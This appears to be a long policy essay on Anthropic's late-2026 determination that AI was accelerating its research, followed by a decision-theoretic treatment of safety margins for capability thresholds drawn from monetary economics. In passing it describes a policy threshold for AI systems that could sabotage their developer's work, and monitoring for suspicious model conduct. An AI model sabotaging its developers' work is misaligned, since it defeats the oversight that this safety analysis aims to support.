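Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The researchers who leaned the other way were judging the situation in July, so both could be right. If Anthropic's pace had doubled overnight in mid-October 2025, the year to mid-July 2026 would include three months at the old pace and nine at the new one, for an average of 1.75 times the old pace. The average would not reach 2 until mid-October 2026. METR avoids this delay by measuring only from October 2025 onward, but that leaves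 it with fewer models and a wider margin of error.

### Three filings in sixteen days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and US law required it to describe the risks to investors. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. In the original version, as quoted by Zinner, the company warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

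In an amendment on November 2, Anthropic added that this had already occurred. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report on the Chinese site DoNews, says that Anthropic based this assessment on internal estimates and expectations for future models, and had not found any current model to be past the threshold.

This position was odd because the threshold counts expectations. A company that expects a doubling in speed has already met it, so "may imminently meet" amounts to a prediction that the company may soon expect a doubling. The difficulty arises because the policy does not state how probable a doubling has to be, or how soon, before Anthropic "expects" it. If no horizon applies, any company that believes AI will eventually automate its research could declare the threshold met today. A declaration means much more if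 the doubling has to be more likely than not within a year.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, stated that Anthropic did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a second amendment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It also removed the sentence about not having designated any current model. METR's study had come out between the two amendments, which suggests a connection but does not prove one.

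The two November documents are compatible. Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's whole research staff, so it did not meet the threshold by the first route. The second route depends on the pace of progress from one model to the next, and it allows the company to count models that do not exist yet. Similarly, a central bank can report that inflation is on target and raise interest rates the same day because it expects inflation to rise.

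The compatibility creates a problem, though, because other parts of the policy depend on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic calls a model that crosses it "highly capable", and must get a full external review of any risk report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. If the company has crossed the threshold because of future models, it could argue that no current model is highly capable and that the review requirement does not yet apply. Anthropic may well not argue this, but the policy's wording allows it.

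### Whether to trust a forecast that outsiders cannot see

The case for acting on expectations is fairly strong here. Benchmark results describe research that has already been done, and Anthropic admits it recognized one acceleration late. The protections for this threshold also take a long time to build. Among other measures, the policy recommends that the industry adopt security that even the best-resourced states could not easily defeat, and controls that bind a developer's own chief executive. A company that waited to observe a full year at double speed before starting this work would start a year late, when its models were improving fastest.

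A false alarm would do little harm by comparison. Anthropic would want most of the safeguards it has promised at this threshold anyway, so starting them early would waste little. A false alarm would do more harm if the threshold triggered a pause in development.

Zinner objects that outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR listed forecasts of future models' results among the material it could not disclose. Anthropic did not say in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Outsiders can at least argue about an observed factor of 1.9, but they have no basis for assessing a bare statement that the company expects 2.

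How much this matters depends on what the forecast is used for. Because the policy's wording is "observe or expect", a low forecast cannot cancel a doubling that Anthropic has already observed. A secret forecast that the threshold will be met is also more believable than one that it won't, because it imposes duties on the forecaster instead of delaying them. Yet the policy also requires that the trend look likely to bring even greater acceleration, which is itself a forecast. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could observe a doubling, privately predict that the acceleration would level off, and conclude that the threshold had not been met.

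Anthropic also had mixed incentives in November. A company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose a risk too early rather than too late. It may also benefit from telling investors that its research is speeding up, a point 杨 makes about the November 2 amendment. These motives make the announcement weaker evidence than it would have been without a share sale, though they don't show that the forecast was wrong.

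The forecasting record is short and not very good. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Underestimates like these support acting early. They also show that informed people can be far off within a single year, and there is no reason to think their forecasts will always be too low.

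Central banks have found a partial answer. The Federal Reserve keeps its staff forecasts confidential when it makes a decision and publishes them about five years later, which let Orphanides compare them with what happened. Five years would be too long for AI, but a company could publish its forecasts after, say, a year, when they would be less useful to competitors. These forecasts could be checked much sooner than a forecast of catastrophe. If Anthropic wrote down the value it expected its index to have in mid-2027, anyone with access to the later scores could see whether it had been right. This would not help people decide now whether to trust the November determination, but it would help them judge the next one.

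### What the determination changed

Declaring the threshold met did not commit Anthropic to stop or slow down. Its plan for this threshold consists of ambitious security research, systematic tests of how its models behave, better internal attacks on its safeguards, published risk reports with outside review, and what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. In that state, the company would keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious conduct by staff or the models.

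Some of this was under way or finished before November. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the work on internal attacks as completed on October 6, almost three months ahead of target. The company had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, and compared the system's results with what outsiders, offered rewards, had found between April and September. Anthropic had also given METR the access needed for an outside review of its research risks.

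The policy also contains a stronger commitment. If Anthropic has developed or will "imminently develop" a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The word "imminently" makes this rule depend on a forecast too. But the rule also requires clear evidence about competitors, whose best models may be secret, so it is unlikely to apply while several companies have similarly capable models.

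In the following weeks, the visible effects were mostly on the public debate. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report on November 19 that Anthropic had activated part of its policy ahead of the share sale. It also relayed criticism of the race to build self-improving AI from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Anthropic had told investors that it was still assessing the data and working out the implications.

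More substantial changes may follow. In the November 2 amendment, according to 杨, Anthropic wrote that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, even if that became possible, and that it was considering changing its policy to preserve human control. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes another plan, announced on October 19, for a framework on how fast AI development should go. The current policy mostly attaches safeguards to models, which does not suit a threshold defined by speed well. Anthropic's next risk report is due by mid-February and will have to address whether the company has crossed its thresholds and whether it meets the standards it recommends for them.

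## Caution under uncertainty and the size of the safety margin

Any developer with an uncertain estimate has to decide how likely a threshold crossing must be before it acts. Anthropic's policy leaves this question open for its AI research threshold. Since the 1950s, economists have studied how uncertainty should change a decision, and their answer depends on what the decision-maker is unsure about. Uncertainty can make no difference, or it can be a reason to do less or to do more.

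### Acting on the best estimate

Suppose a central bank wants to raise output by y*. Output rises by the amount u that the bank chooses, plus a random disturbance e that averages zero. The bank minds a miss in proportion to its square, so missing by 2 points is four times as bad as missing by 1. Its expected loss is

E(u + e − y*)² = (u − y*)² + variance of e

The bank cannot change the variance of e, so its best choice is u = y*, however large or small the disturbances are. Economists call this certainty equivalence. The bank acts on its best estimate as if it were certain. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2019), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, credit the idea to a 1957 work by the economist Henri Theil.

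Some uncertainty about the natural rate of interest is harmless in this way. Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, found that it did not change the best policy in a simple model of the economy. John Williams, who then led the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, also helped produce the best-known estimates of that rate.

The best estimate is usually smaller than the raw reading, though. Suppose the output gap averages zero and a bank's measurement errors vary as much as the gap. On average, half of any reading is then noise. If the reading is −4 percent, the best estimate is −2 percent, and the bank should respond in full to that estimate. An observer who looks only at the raw reading would think the response timid.

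Certainty equivalence does not apply to capability thresholds because it depends on squared loss. With a threshold, an error in the estimate matters only near the cutoff, where even a small error can put a dangerous model on the market without protection. Squared loss also penalizes errors in both directions equally, but an unnecessary filter is less harmful than a catastrophe.

### Brainard's case for doing less

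In 1967 the economist William Brainard considered a policymaker who is unsure how strongly the policy works. Output now changes by θu, where θ has an average of θ̄ and a standard deviation of σ. The expected loss becomes

E(θu − y*)² = (θ̄u − y*)² + σ²u²

The last term grows with the size of the action, because a larger move multiplies the unknown θ by a larger number. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

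2θ̄(θ̄u − y*) + 2σ²u = 0

u = θ̄y* / (θ̄² + σ²)

If θ̄ = 1 and σ = 0.5, then u = y*/1.25, which is 80 percent of the full response. If a bank wants to raise output by 2 points, the full response has an expected loss of 0.25 × 2² = 1. The smaller response of 1.6 misses by 0.4 on average, but its expected loss is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8.

The size of the reduction depends on the ratio θ̄/σ. Williams calculates that the best response is 80 percent of the full one when this ratio is 2, and 50 percent when it is 1. Even a policymaker who knows very little about the strength of the tool should therefore still respond substantially.

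Central bankers took up the idea in the 1990s, largely through Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, quotes his advice to work out the right policy while ignoring uncertainty "and then do less". Blinder thought this extremely wise but admitted that the result was not robust. According to *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, the idea also came up in the minutes of the Bank's policy committee in 1998.

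Williams used it to answer critics who thought the Federal Reserve was doing too little for the unemployed in 2013. With its interest rate near zero, the Fed was relying on bond purchases, whose effects it knew less well. In Williams's model, a central bank should use its most predictable tool to the limit before turning to a less predictable one, because both tools work through the same channel. If two tools have independent errors, combining them is better. Splitting the work between two such tools, each with θ̄ = 1 and σ = 0.5, cuts the expected loss in the example from 0.8 to 0.44. The same reasoning supports layering different AI safeguards, as long as a single trick cannot defeat all of them.

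Brainard's reasoning favors a smaller release when a developer is unsure about a model, perhaps to vetted customers first. In the formula, the choice that adds no uncertainty is u = 0, which for a central bank means leaving policy alone. For a developer, the closest equivalent is leaving the model unreleased, because the release is the action with effects that nobody can predict well. Brainard's result is therefore not a reason for an unsure developer to add fewer safeguards. This argument rests on the comparison with central banking, not on evidence about AI.

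### When uncertainty calls for doing more

Brainard's own paper included cases in which uncertainty calls for a stronger response, and later economists found others. Dupraz and colleagues cite Ulf Söderström, who showed in 2002 that a central bank may need to respond more strongly if it is unsure how persistent inflation is. Suppose inflation is x points off target this year and will be ρx points off next year if the bank does nothing. If ρ has mean ρ̄ and standard deviation σ, next year's expected squared miss is (ρ̄² + σ²)x². With ρ̄ = 0.8 and no uncertainty, this is 0.64x². With σ = 0.4 it is 0.80x², which is 25 percent larger. A stronger response reduces this added risk because the unknown number multiplies whatever miss the bank leaves uncorrected, rather than multiplying the bank's action as in Brainard's argument for caution.

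Marc Giannoni, also in 2002, found that a bank guarding against the worst case should track the natural rate of interest more aggressively. A year earlier, Laurence Meyer, then a Federal Reserve governor, and the economists Eric Swanson and Volker Wieland had proposed a rule with two strengths of response. If the natural rate of unemployment could be anywhere between 5 and 6 percent, for example, the central bank should respond weakly while unemployment is inside that range and strongly once it is clearly outside. This works for a central bank because small misses inside the range do little harm. An AI developer should be wary of copying the rule, since a model whose estimated capability falls inside the uncertain range may already be dangerous.

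Caution can also be self-defeating when the public expects it. Dupraz and colleagues studied a central bank that is known to follow Brainard's advice. Suppose everyone foresees a shock that will lower inflation by 1 point, and a 1-point cut in the interest rate would offset it. With σ = 0.5, the bank offsets only 80 percent of any shortfall, so the public expects inflation to end up below target, and that expectation lowers inflation further. The process settles when people expect inflation to be 0.25 points below target. The bank then faces a total shortfall of 1.25 points, and offsetting 80 percent of it takes a full 1-point cut. The bank has cut its rate as much as a bolder bank would have, but inflation is still below target. Dupraz and colleagues call this a cautiousness bias. It has no direct counterpart in AI, because a model's capability does not depend on what people expect the developer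 to do.

In *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve, Powell (2018) compared Brainard's principle to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine of unknown strength. He named two cases in which doing too little is worse than doing too much: when the central bank is trying to prevent a severe event such as a financial crisis, and when people start to lose confidence that inflation will return to target.

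The speech also described a case in which waiting worked. In mid-1996 US unemployment was below the estimated natural rate, and many Federal Reserve officials wanted to raise interest rates. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, kept persuading them to wait one more meeting for clearer signs of inflation. They raised rates only once before late 1998, and inflation fell. Waiting was a reasonable gamble because people trusted the Federal Reserve to control inflation, so a wrong guess would probably have led to a small rise in inflation that it could reverse. A developer who releases a lightly protected model while waiting for better evidence has no similar assurance that the harm from a wrong guess would be small and reversible.

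### A trigger for a yes-or-no decision

A framework usually calls for a whole package of safeguards or none of it, so the developer needs a trigger instead of a percentage response. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, A the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the developer activates the safeguards, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − p)A. If it does not, the expected cost is pM. Activating is the better choice when

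(1 − p)A < pM, or p > A / (A + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of a crossing exceeds 5 percent. Waiting until a crossing is more likely than not makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

M includes only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. If a filter would stop only half of that harm, M is halved and the trigger in this example rises from 5 to 9.5 percent. The higher trigger offers little reassurance, because a weak filter may also be a reason to restrict access to the model.

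If the error in the estimate follows the normal bell curve, the rule can be written in terms of test results. Let ĉ be the estimated capability, T the threshold and s the standard error, or the typical size of the error. The chance that the true capability is above T reaches 5 percent when the estimate is 1.645 standard errors below it, so the developer should activate the safeguards when

ĉ > T − 1.645s

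With a threshold of 100 and a standard error of 4, the trigger is 93.4. The distance of 6.6 points is the safety margin. Other cost ratios give other margins:

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds | Margin in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.84 |
| 19 | 5% | 1.645 |
| 99 | 1% | 2.33 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 3.09 |

The margin grows slowly as M rises, so a developer does not need a precise figure for M. Treating a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 99 times, adds only 0.76 standard errors. But this assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Under a common alternative with more frequent large errors (Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard error), the last margin in the table would be 5.9 standard errors instead of 3.09. Nobody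 has enough data on AI evaluations to know which curve is closer to the truth.

The margin covers errors that could go either way. If tests also tend to underestimate a model's capability, the developer should first correct the estimate and then subtract the margin.

### Noisy tests and growing capability

A less accurate test should trigger safeguards earlier. Suppose a model's estimated capability is 90 and the threshold is 100. With a standard error of 4, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is 0.6 percent, so a developer that adds safeguards when this chance reaches 5 percent can wait. With a standard error of 8, the chance is 10.6 percent, and the developer should act on the same estimate.

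This gives a company a reason to test well. Reducing the error from 8 to 4 raises the trigger from 86.8 to 93.4, which lets the company put off costly safeguards for longer. If safeguards applied only when the estimate reached 100, greater precision would not give the company this extra time.

The margins for current tests could be very large. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval that extended up to 66 hours. If the interval is read as a probability distribution, the true figure had a 2.5 percent chance of being above 66 hours. A developer for whom a miss is 39 times as bad as a false alarm would therefore have had to treat the model as past any threshold below 66 hours. At the recent pace of progress, that developer would activate safeguards almost nine months before the best estimate reached the threshold.

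The developer also has to allow for what happens before the next test. Users find better tools for a finished model, and a model still in training becomes more capable. If capability grows by g points a month and the next test is t months away, the rule becomes

ĉ > T − zs − gt

where z is the number of standard errors from the table. With growth of half a point a month and a test every six months, the trigger falls from 93.4 to 90.4. If the safeguards themselves take longer than six months to build, t should be that longer period.

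Testing more often reduces t but can make each test worse. In October 2024 Anthropic began requiring a full assessment after six months of improvements in elicitation instead of three. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the shorter interval had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of developing better methods. In the example, three more months of growth add 1.5 points to the margin, so the longer interval is worthwhile if it reduces the standard error by more than 1.5/1.645, or about 0.9 points.

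### Releases that cannot be undone

A central bank that sets the wrong interest rate can change it at the next meeting. A developer that offers a model through its own service can likewise add a filter or withdraw the model when it discovers a dangerous capability it had missed. But once it has published the weights, it can't do either to the copies other people have.

Publishing a model's weights raises M because the harm from a miss lasts longer. Suppose the developer of a hosted model would discover a miss after six months, while people would keep using a published model for three years. If harm accumulates at a steady rate, a miss does six times as much harm when the weights are published. That makes it 114 times as harmful as a false alarm, up from 19 times. The trigger probability then falls from 5 to 0.9 percent, and z rises to 2.38.

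Growth makes an even larger difference. The allowance for the hosted model has to cover growth only until the next test, but the allowance for published weights has to cover it for as long as people use them. At half a point a month, the allowance is 18 points for published weights and 3 for the hosted model. The trigger for published weights is then 100 − 9.5 − 18 = 72.5, compared with 90.4 for the hosted model.

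Publishing weights also has large benefits, for example for researchers who want to study or adapt a model, so a false alarm does more harm if it leads a developer to withhold them. If A also rose sixfold, z would go back to 1.645, but the 18 points for growth would remain. Anthropic notes that users can probably remove or bypass the safeguards on a model with published weights easily by training it further, so such a model may be unable to pass Anthropic's own tests of resistance to misuse.

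A company can switch on a filter the day it learns that a model is dangerous, but improving security then will not recover weights that have already been stolen. The company should therefore strengthen security at a lower estimated capability than the one at which it adds filters, unless the security is much more expensive.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy had an explicit margin, a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. A model has six times the effective compute of another if it performs as well as the other would after training with six times the computing power.

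Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute grew 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, the sixfold buffer equalled about log 6 / log 35 = 0.5 years of progress. The company ran a full assessment after each fourfold increase, so a model just outside the buffer at one test could be about a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 from the threshold by the next. That would leave about six weeks of progress as an allowance for testing error.

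Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024. It explained that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the buffer's precise size with confidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats this explanation in its list of past changes. The explanation is a weak argument for having no number, because not knowing how wrong a test might be is a reason for a larger margin.

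The replacement for the buffer was better than the explanation suggests. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, allowing for improvements by users and for the possibility that someone would steal the model and train it further. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". This margin widened automatically as the tests became less informative, unlike the fixed sixfold buffer. If a model was barely below the threshold, Anthropic could also limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until the stronger safeguards were ready. But "unlikely" could mean 20 percent or 1 percent, and an outsider could not check whether the company had met this standard.

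*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, notes that under those rules Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The possibility of a pause makes A much larger, which, by the formula, justifies waiting for more evidence.

For automated AI research, Anthropic's current policy has reversed the burden of proof. The threshold now counts as met "if we determine" that the conditions hold. In August 2026 Anthropic privately thought it plausible that it had passed the required factor of 2, but it did not declare the threshold met. Under the 2025 rule, it would have had to act as though it had crossed the threshold, because it could hardly have shown that a crossing was unlikely. The new approach is hard to justify by the harm each kind of error could do, since it treats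 a missed crossing as hardly worse than a false alarm. The practical difference was smaller, though, because Anthropic was already working on many of the safeguards.

The same policy is more cautious about AI systems that might sabotage their developer's work. Its threshold for sabotage applies once it is "plausible" that a system could sabotage that work in a way that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. The developer's safety argument can be fairly simple at first but must become stronger as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

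### Precautionary activation

The main test of the 2025 rule came with Claude Opus 4. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged that the model was far enough below the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it saw some improvement on related tasks. It decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not it had established that the protections were necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted to be ready before it needed the safeguards and expected to have to improve them through use.

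Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of these tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them, but it left open a return to the weaker safeguards. It also noted that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model approaches a threshold, so the evidence may arrive too late for the closest decisions.

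OpenAI has made similar decisions. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex. But when it found that Astra might qualify as Critical, it waited for more evidence. A Critical finding can halt development, so a false alarm would be much more damaging than at the High level, but so would a miss. Without figures for both, nobody can tell whether OpenAI was right to wait.

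Google DeepMind's alert threshold mainly allows for gains in capability between full assessments. When Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, Google planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards, but did not treat the model as having reached the critical level.

If some safeguards are more burdensome than others, it makes sense to introduce them in steps. Suppose a miss causes a loss of 100 units and each of three measures would prevent it. If monitoring causes a loss of 1 unit when it is unnecessary, it is worth starting at a probability of 1 percent. On the same basis, filters that cause a loss of 10 are worth activating at 9 percent, and a pause that causes a loss of 50 is worth imposing at 33 percent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body whose members include the largest developers, describes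 frameworks with tiers that lead to action "well before intolerable risk levels are reached". Anthropic's current policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards may be sensible for automated AI research, but it has not set any.

The EU's Code of Practice makes a safety margin an explicit part of deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for gains in capability after the assessment, for weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments, and for safeguards that fail or attackers get around. These correspond to gt, s and the share of M that the safeguards prevent. The Code does not say how large the margin should be. To calculate it from past accuracy, a company would need a record of how its estimates had changed, and few such records exist.

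### The costs of constant precaution

If a company activates safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, outsiders learn little about the model from the activation. With a 5 percent trigger, they learn only that the company puts the probability of a crossing above 5 percent, so a government that would act at 50 percent cannot tell whether to act. Anthropic ran into this problem. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but in February 2026 it conceded that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

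A company can keep the cautious trigger and still inform readers by publishing its probability alongside its decision. It could say, "We think there is a 10 percent chance that this model has crossed the threshold, and we act at 5 percent," which would be more useful than a label. Anthropic did part of this in 2025 when it stated that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards.

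Even with this precaution, the threshold could separate two models from the same generation. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards because its improvements were more modest and did not approach the threshold.

The objection is stronger when M is enormous. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the trigger is 0.01 percent, and no available test can show that a capable model is below it. The company might as well apply the safeguard to every capable model and save the cost of testing. That may be the right policy when the safeguard is cheap, but when it is expensive, both mistakes are serious and the estimate still matters.

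Caution also burdens legitimate users. In an invented example, suppose a service receives 100 million harmless requests and 10 dangerous ones a day, and its filter wrongly blocks one in a thousand of the harmless ones. The filter would block 100,000 harmless requests a day to stop at most 10 dangerous ones. Biologists would probably be affected more than most users because their ordinary questions resemble the dangerous ones.

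Anthropic accepted that false positives were inevitable but expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. It initially aimed its real-time filters only at biological weapons, reported that they added "only moderate compute overhead", and exempted some vetted organizations from them. Nine months later, it described the costs to the company as reasonable. That is the company's own judgment, and it does not measure what blocked users lost. But exemptions and more accurate filters reduce A, and a less harmful false alarm justifies an earlier trigger. If A is halved in the original example, the trigger falls from 5 to 2.6 percent.

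Precaution is also easier to justify if the company keeps looking for evidence that would let it lift the safeguards. The long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported had not settled the question by February 2026, and the safeguards were still in place. The formula gives a rough limit on what such research is worth. If the chance of a crossing is 10 percent, there is a 90 percent chance that the safeguards are unnecessary, so a study that settled the matter immediately would be worth up to 0.9A. An expensive trial is not worth running if the safeguards cost little, but it could easily be worth running if the alternative is a long pause.

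## Rules that hold up when the model is wrong

The formulas for a safety margin assume that the developer knows roughly how its estimates go wrong. If the developer misunderstands how test results relate to ability, or how ability leads to harm, the margin will be wrong too. Economists use the term "model uncertainty" for doubt about which equations describe the world, as opposed to doubt about the numbers that go into them.

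Suppose a central bank believes that each extra point of unemployment lowers inflation by half a point. This month's unemployment figure may be off by a tenth of a point, which is noise in the data. The true effect on inflation may be 0.3 points instead of half a point, which is uncertainty about a parameter. Brainard recommended doing less in this case. Or inflation may depend mainly on what people expect the bank to do next year. Then the bank has the wrong equation, and a better estimate of the effect won't fix it. An AI developer can likewise have a noisy test score, a poor estimate of how much a tenfold increase in computing power adds to that score, or a mistaken belief that dangerous abilities grow smoothly with computing power.

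More data reduce the effect of noise and improve parameter estimates, but they often cannot show which model is right. Orphanides and Williams (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates*, fitted equations for US inflation over the coming year using seven different treatments of the natural rate of unemployment. Typical errors ranged from 1.11 to 1.16 percentage points, so the fit gave almost no reason to prefer one treatment. The choice still matters, because eleven methods, all applied with hindsight, put the natural rate for 1980 between 6.2 and 9.8 percent.

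A robust rule performs acceptably in several competing models, even if it is best in none. Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland similarly say that a good simple rule should come reasonably close to the best result in each model. Some economists look for such a rule by testing candidates in competing models. Others start from a single model and ask how badly a rule could perform if that model were somewhat wrong.

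### One rule, several models

*Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1998) tested interest-rate rules in four models of the US economy, including the Federal Reserve staff's. In all four, the best simple rules adjusted last quarter's interest rate up or down, whereas Taylor's rule sets the rate from scratch each time. A rule of this kind tuned to one model also came very close to the best results in the other three. More complicated rules did no better in the model they were tuned to and usually did badly in the others.

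But all four models assumed that people look ahead and forecast the economy as well as the model does. Thomas Sargent, an economist who works on robust policy, suggested that the rules had worked well in all four because the models were so alike.

Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, chose three models that differ more. In one, inflation and output depend on expectations of the future, and past values have no effect of their own. In another, only the past matters. A third mixes the two. They tuned a rule with three coefficients to each model and then ran it in the others. The rule was

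i = ρi₋₁ + (1 − ρ)π + απ + βy

where i₋₁ is last quarter's interest rate, π is average inflation over the past year and y is the output gap, with constants left out. The table gives the losses for a central bank that cares equally about inflation and output, and half as much about sudden changes in its interest rate. Lower is better.

| Rule tuned to | Loss, forward-looking model | Loss, mixed model | Loss, backward-looking model |
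|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking model | 10.0 | 28.8 | unstable |
| Mixed model | 12.0 | 21.4 | 77.3 |
| Backward-looking model | 14.4 | 25.8 | 11.5 |
| Lowest average loss | 12.1 | 22.5 | 12.7 |
| Lowest worst loss | 12.3 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| *Best possible in that model* | *9.6* | *19.5* | *11.3* |

The forward-looking rule has ρ = 1.5. If the interest rate is 1 point above normal this quarter, the rule calls for 1.5 points above normal next quarter and 2.25 the quarter after, unless inflation or output falls. People who look ahead expect these increases and cut spending at once, so the bank never has to carry them out. But if people look only at the past, they don't cut spending in advance, the bank keeps raising rates, and the economy becomes unstable.

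The rule with the lowest average loss has ρ = 0.6. Its loss is within 26 percent of the lowest possible in every model. For comparison, the loss from actual US performance was about 125 percent higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s. Levin and Williams also tested the rule in five models they had not used to choose it, and its losses were 5 to 52 percent above the lowest possible. They call this kind of result reasonable, "although not stellar".

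The compromise works because the losses in each model rise slowly as the rule moves away from the best setting. Levin and Williams call this property fault tolerance, a term from engineering. Fault tolerance largely disappears for a bank that cares only about inflation and steady interest rates. The best rule for such a bank responds almost not at all to the output gap in the forward-looking model but strongly in the backward-looking one, because changing output is the bank's only way to affect inflation in that model. The best compromise has an average loss about 60 to 75 percent above the best possible.

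One reading of the exercise is that each member of a policy committee believes a different model, and a robust rule is one they can all accept. An AI company's safety committee could use the same idea. Its members may disagree about how a capability leads to harm and still agree on a safeguard if they all think little would be lost should it prove unnecessary. A long pause is much harder to agree on. This is an inference from the comparison with central banking, and nobody has tested it on AI decisions.

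### Preparing for the worst nearby model

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a different approach, which they took from engineering. The policymaker has a reference model and suspects that it is slightly wrong in some unknown way. To find a safe policy, the policymaker imagines an opponent who picks the most damaging error:

min over u, max over w, of E Σ βᵗ(Lₜ − θwₜ²)

Here u is the policy, w is the opponent's distortion of the model, and L is the loss in each period. E is the average over random events, and β gives future losses less weight. The number θ sets the penalty on the opponent for distorting the model, so a high θ means the policymaker trusts the model. Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing θ so that statistical tests on the available data could not easily distinguish the distorted model from the original.

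A one-period example shows how it works. Inflation is on course to miss its target by x points, and the bank can remove u points of that at a cost of u². The problem becomes

min over u, max over w, of (x + w − u)² + u² − θw²

For a given u, the most damaging distortion is w = (x − u)/(θ − 1). Substituting this back leaves the bank to minimize

[θ/(θ − 1)](x − u)² + u²

If a bank trusts its model completely, θ is infinite and its best response is u = x/2. For a wary bank with θ = 2, the best response is u = 2x/3. With x = 3, the trusting bank removes 1.5 points and the wary bank removes 2. If the model is right, the wary bank's loss is 5 and the trusting bank's is 4.5. If a hidden error adds 1 point to inflation, their losses are 8 and 8.5, respectively.

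The wary bank does more here, but in other cases it should do less. Using an estimated model of the US economy, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen found that guarding against unspecified errors called for a more aggressive rule than the one that would be best if the model were right, while guarding against errors about how the economy moves from one quarter to the next called for a gentler rule. So a policymaker who wants to prepare for the worst needs to specify what might be wrong before deciding whether to do more or less.

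The opponent's powers are also limited because, as Sargent pointed out, the distortions still spread through the economy as the reference model describes. If that description is badly wrong, the protection may be worthless. In the forward-looking model, for example, allowing for uncertain parameters leads to rules with an even larger ρ. Levin and Williams found that rules with ρ above 1 make the backward-looking economy unstable. A bank could therefore follow this method carefully and still choose a policy that is disastrous in a model some of its own staff believe.

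### Which model counts as the worst

A policymaker can also choose the policy whose worst loss across rival models is smallest, as in the table's "lowest worst loss" row. The standard objection is that the most pessimistic model then determines the choice, however implausible it is. The table supports this objection: switching from the lowest average loss to the lowest worst loss cuts the loss in the mixed model from 22.5 to 21.5 but raises it in the backward-looking model from 12.7 to 21.5. The mixed model has this much influence because even the best possible policy has a loss of 19.5 there, although nobody showed that the model was more likely to be true.

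The worst-case rule is fragile too. Its coefficients match those of the rule tuned to the mixed model to one decimal place, yet in the backward-looking model its loss is 21.5 and the other rule's is 77.3. A rounding error in the coefficients is therefore enough to lose most of the protection.

Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, found the same tilt and the same fragility in four models used at the European Central Bank. But they also found that fully insuring against the worst of the four reduced average performance only moderately. They recommend a compromise between average and worst-case performance.

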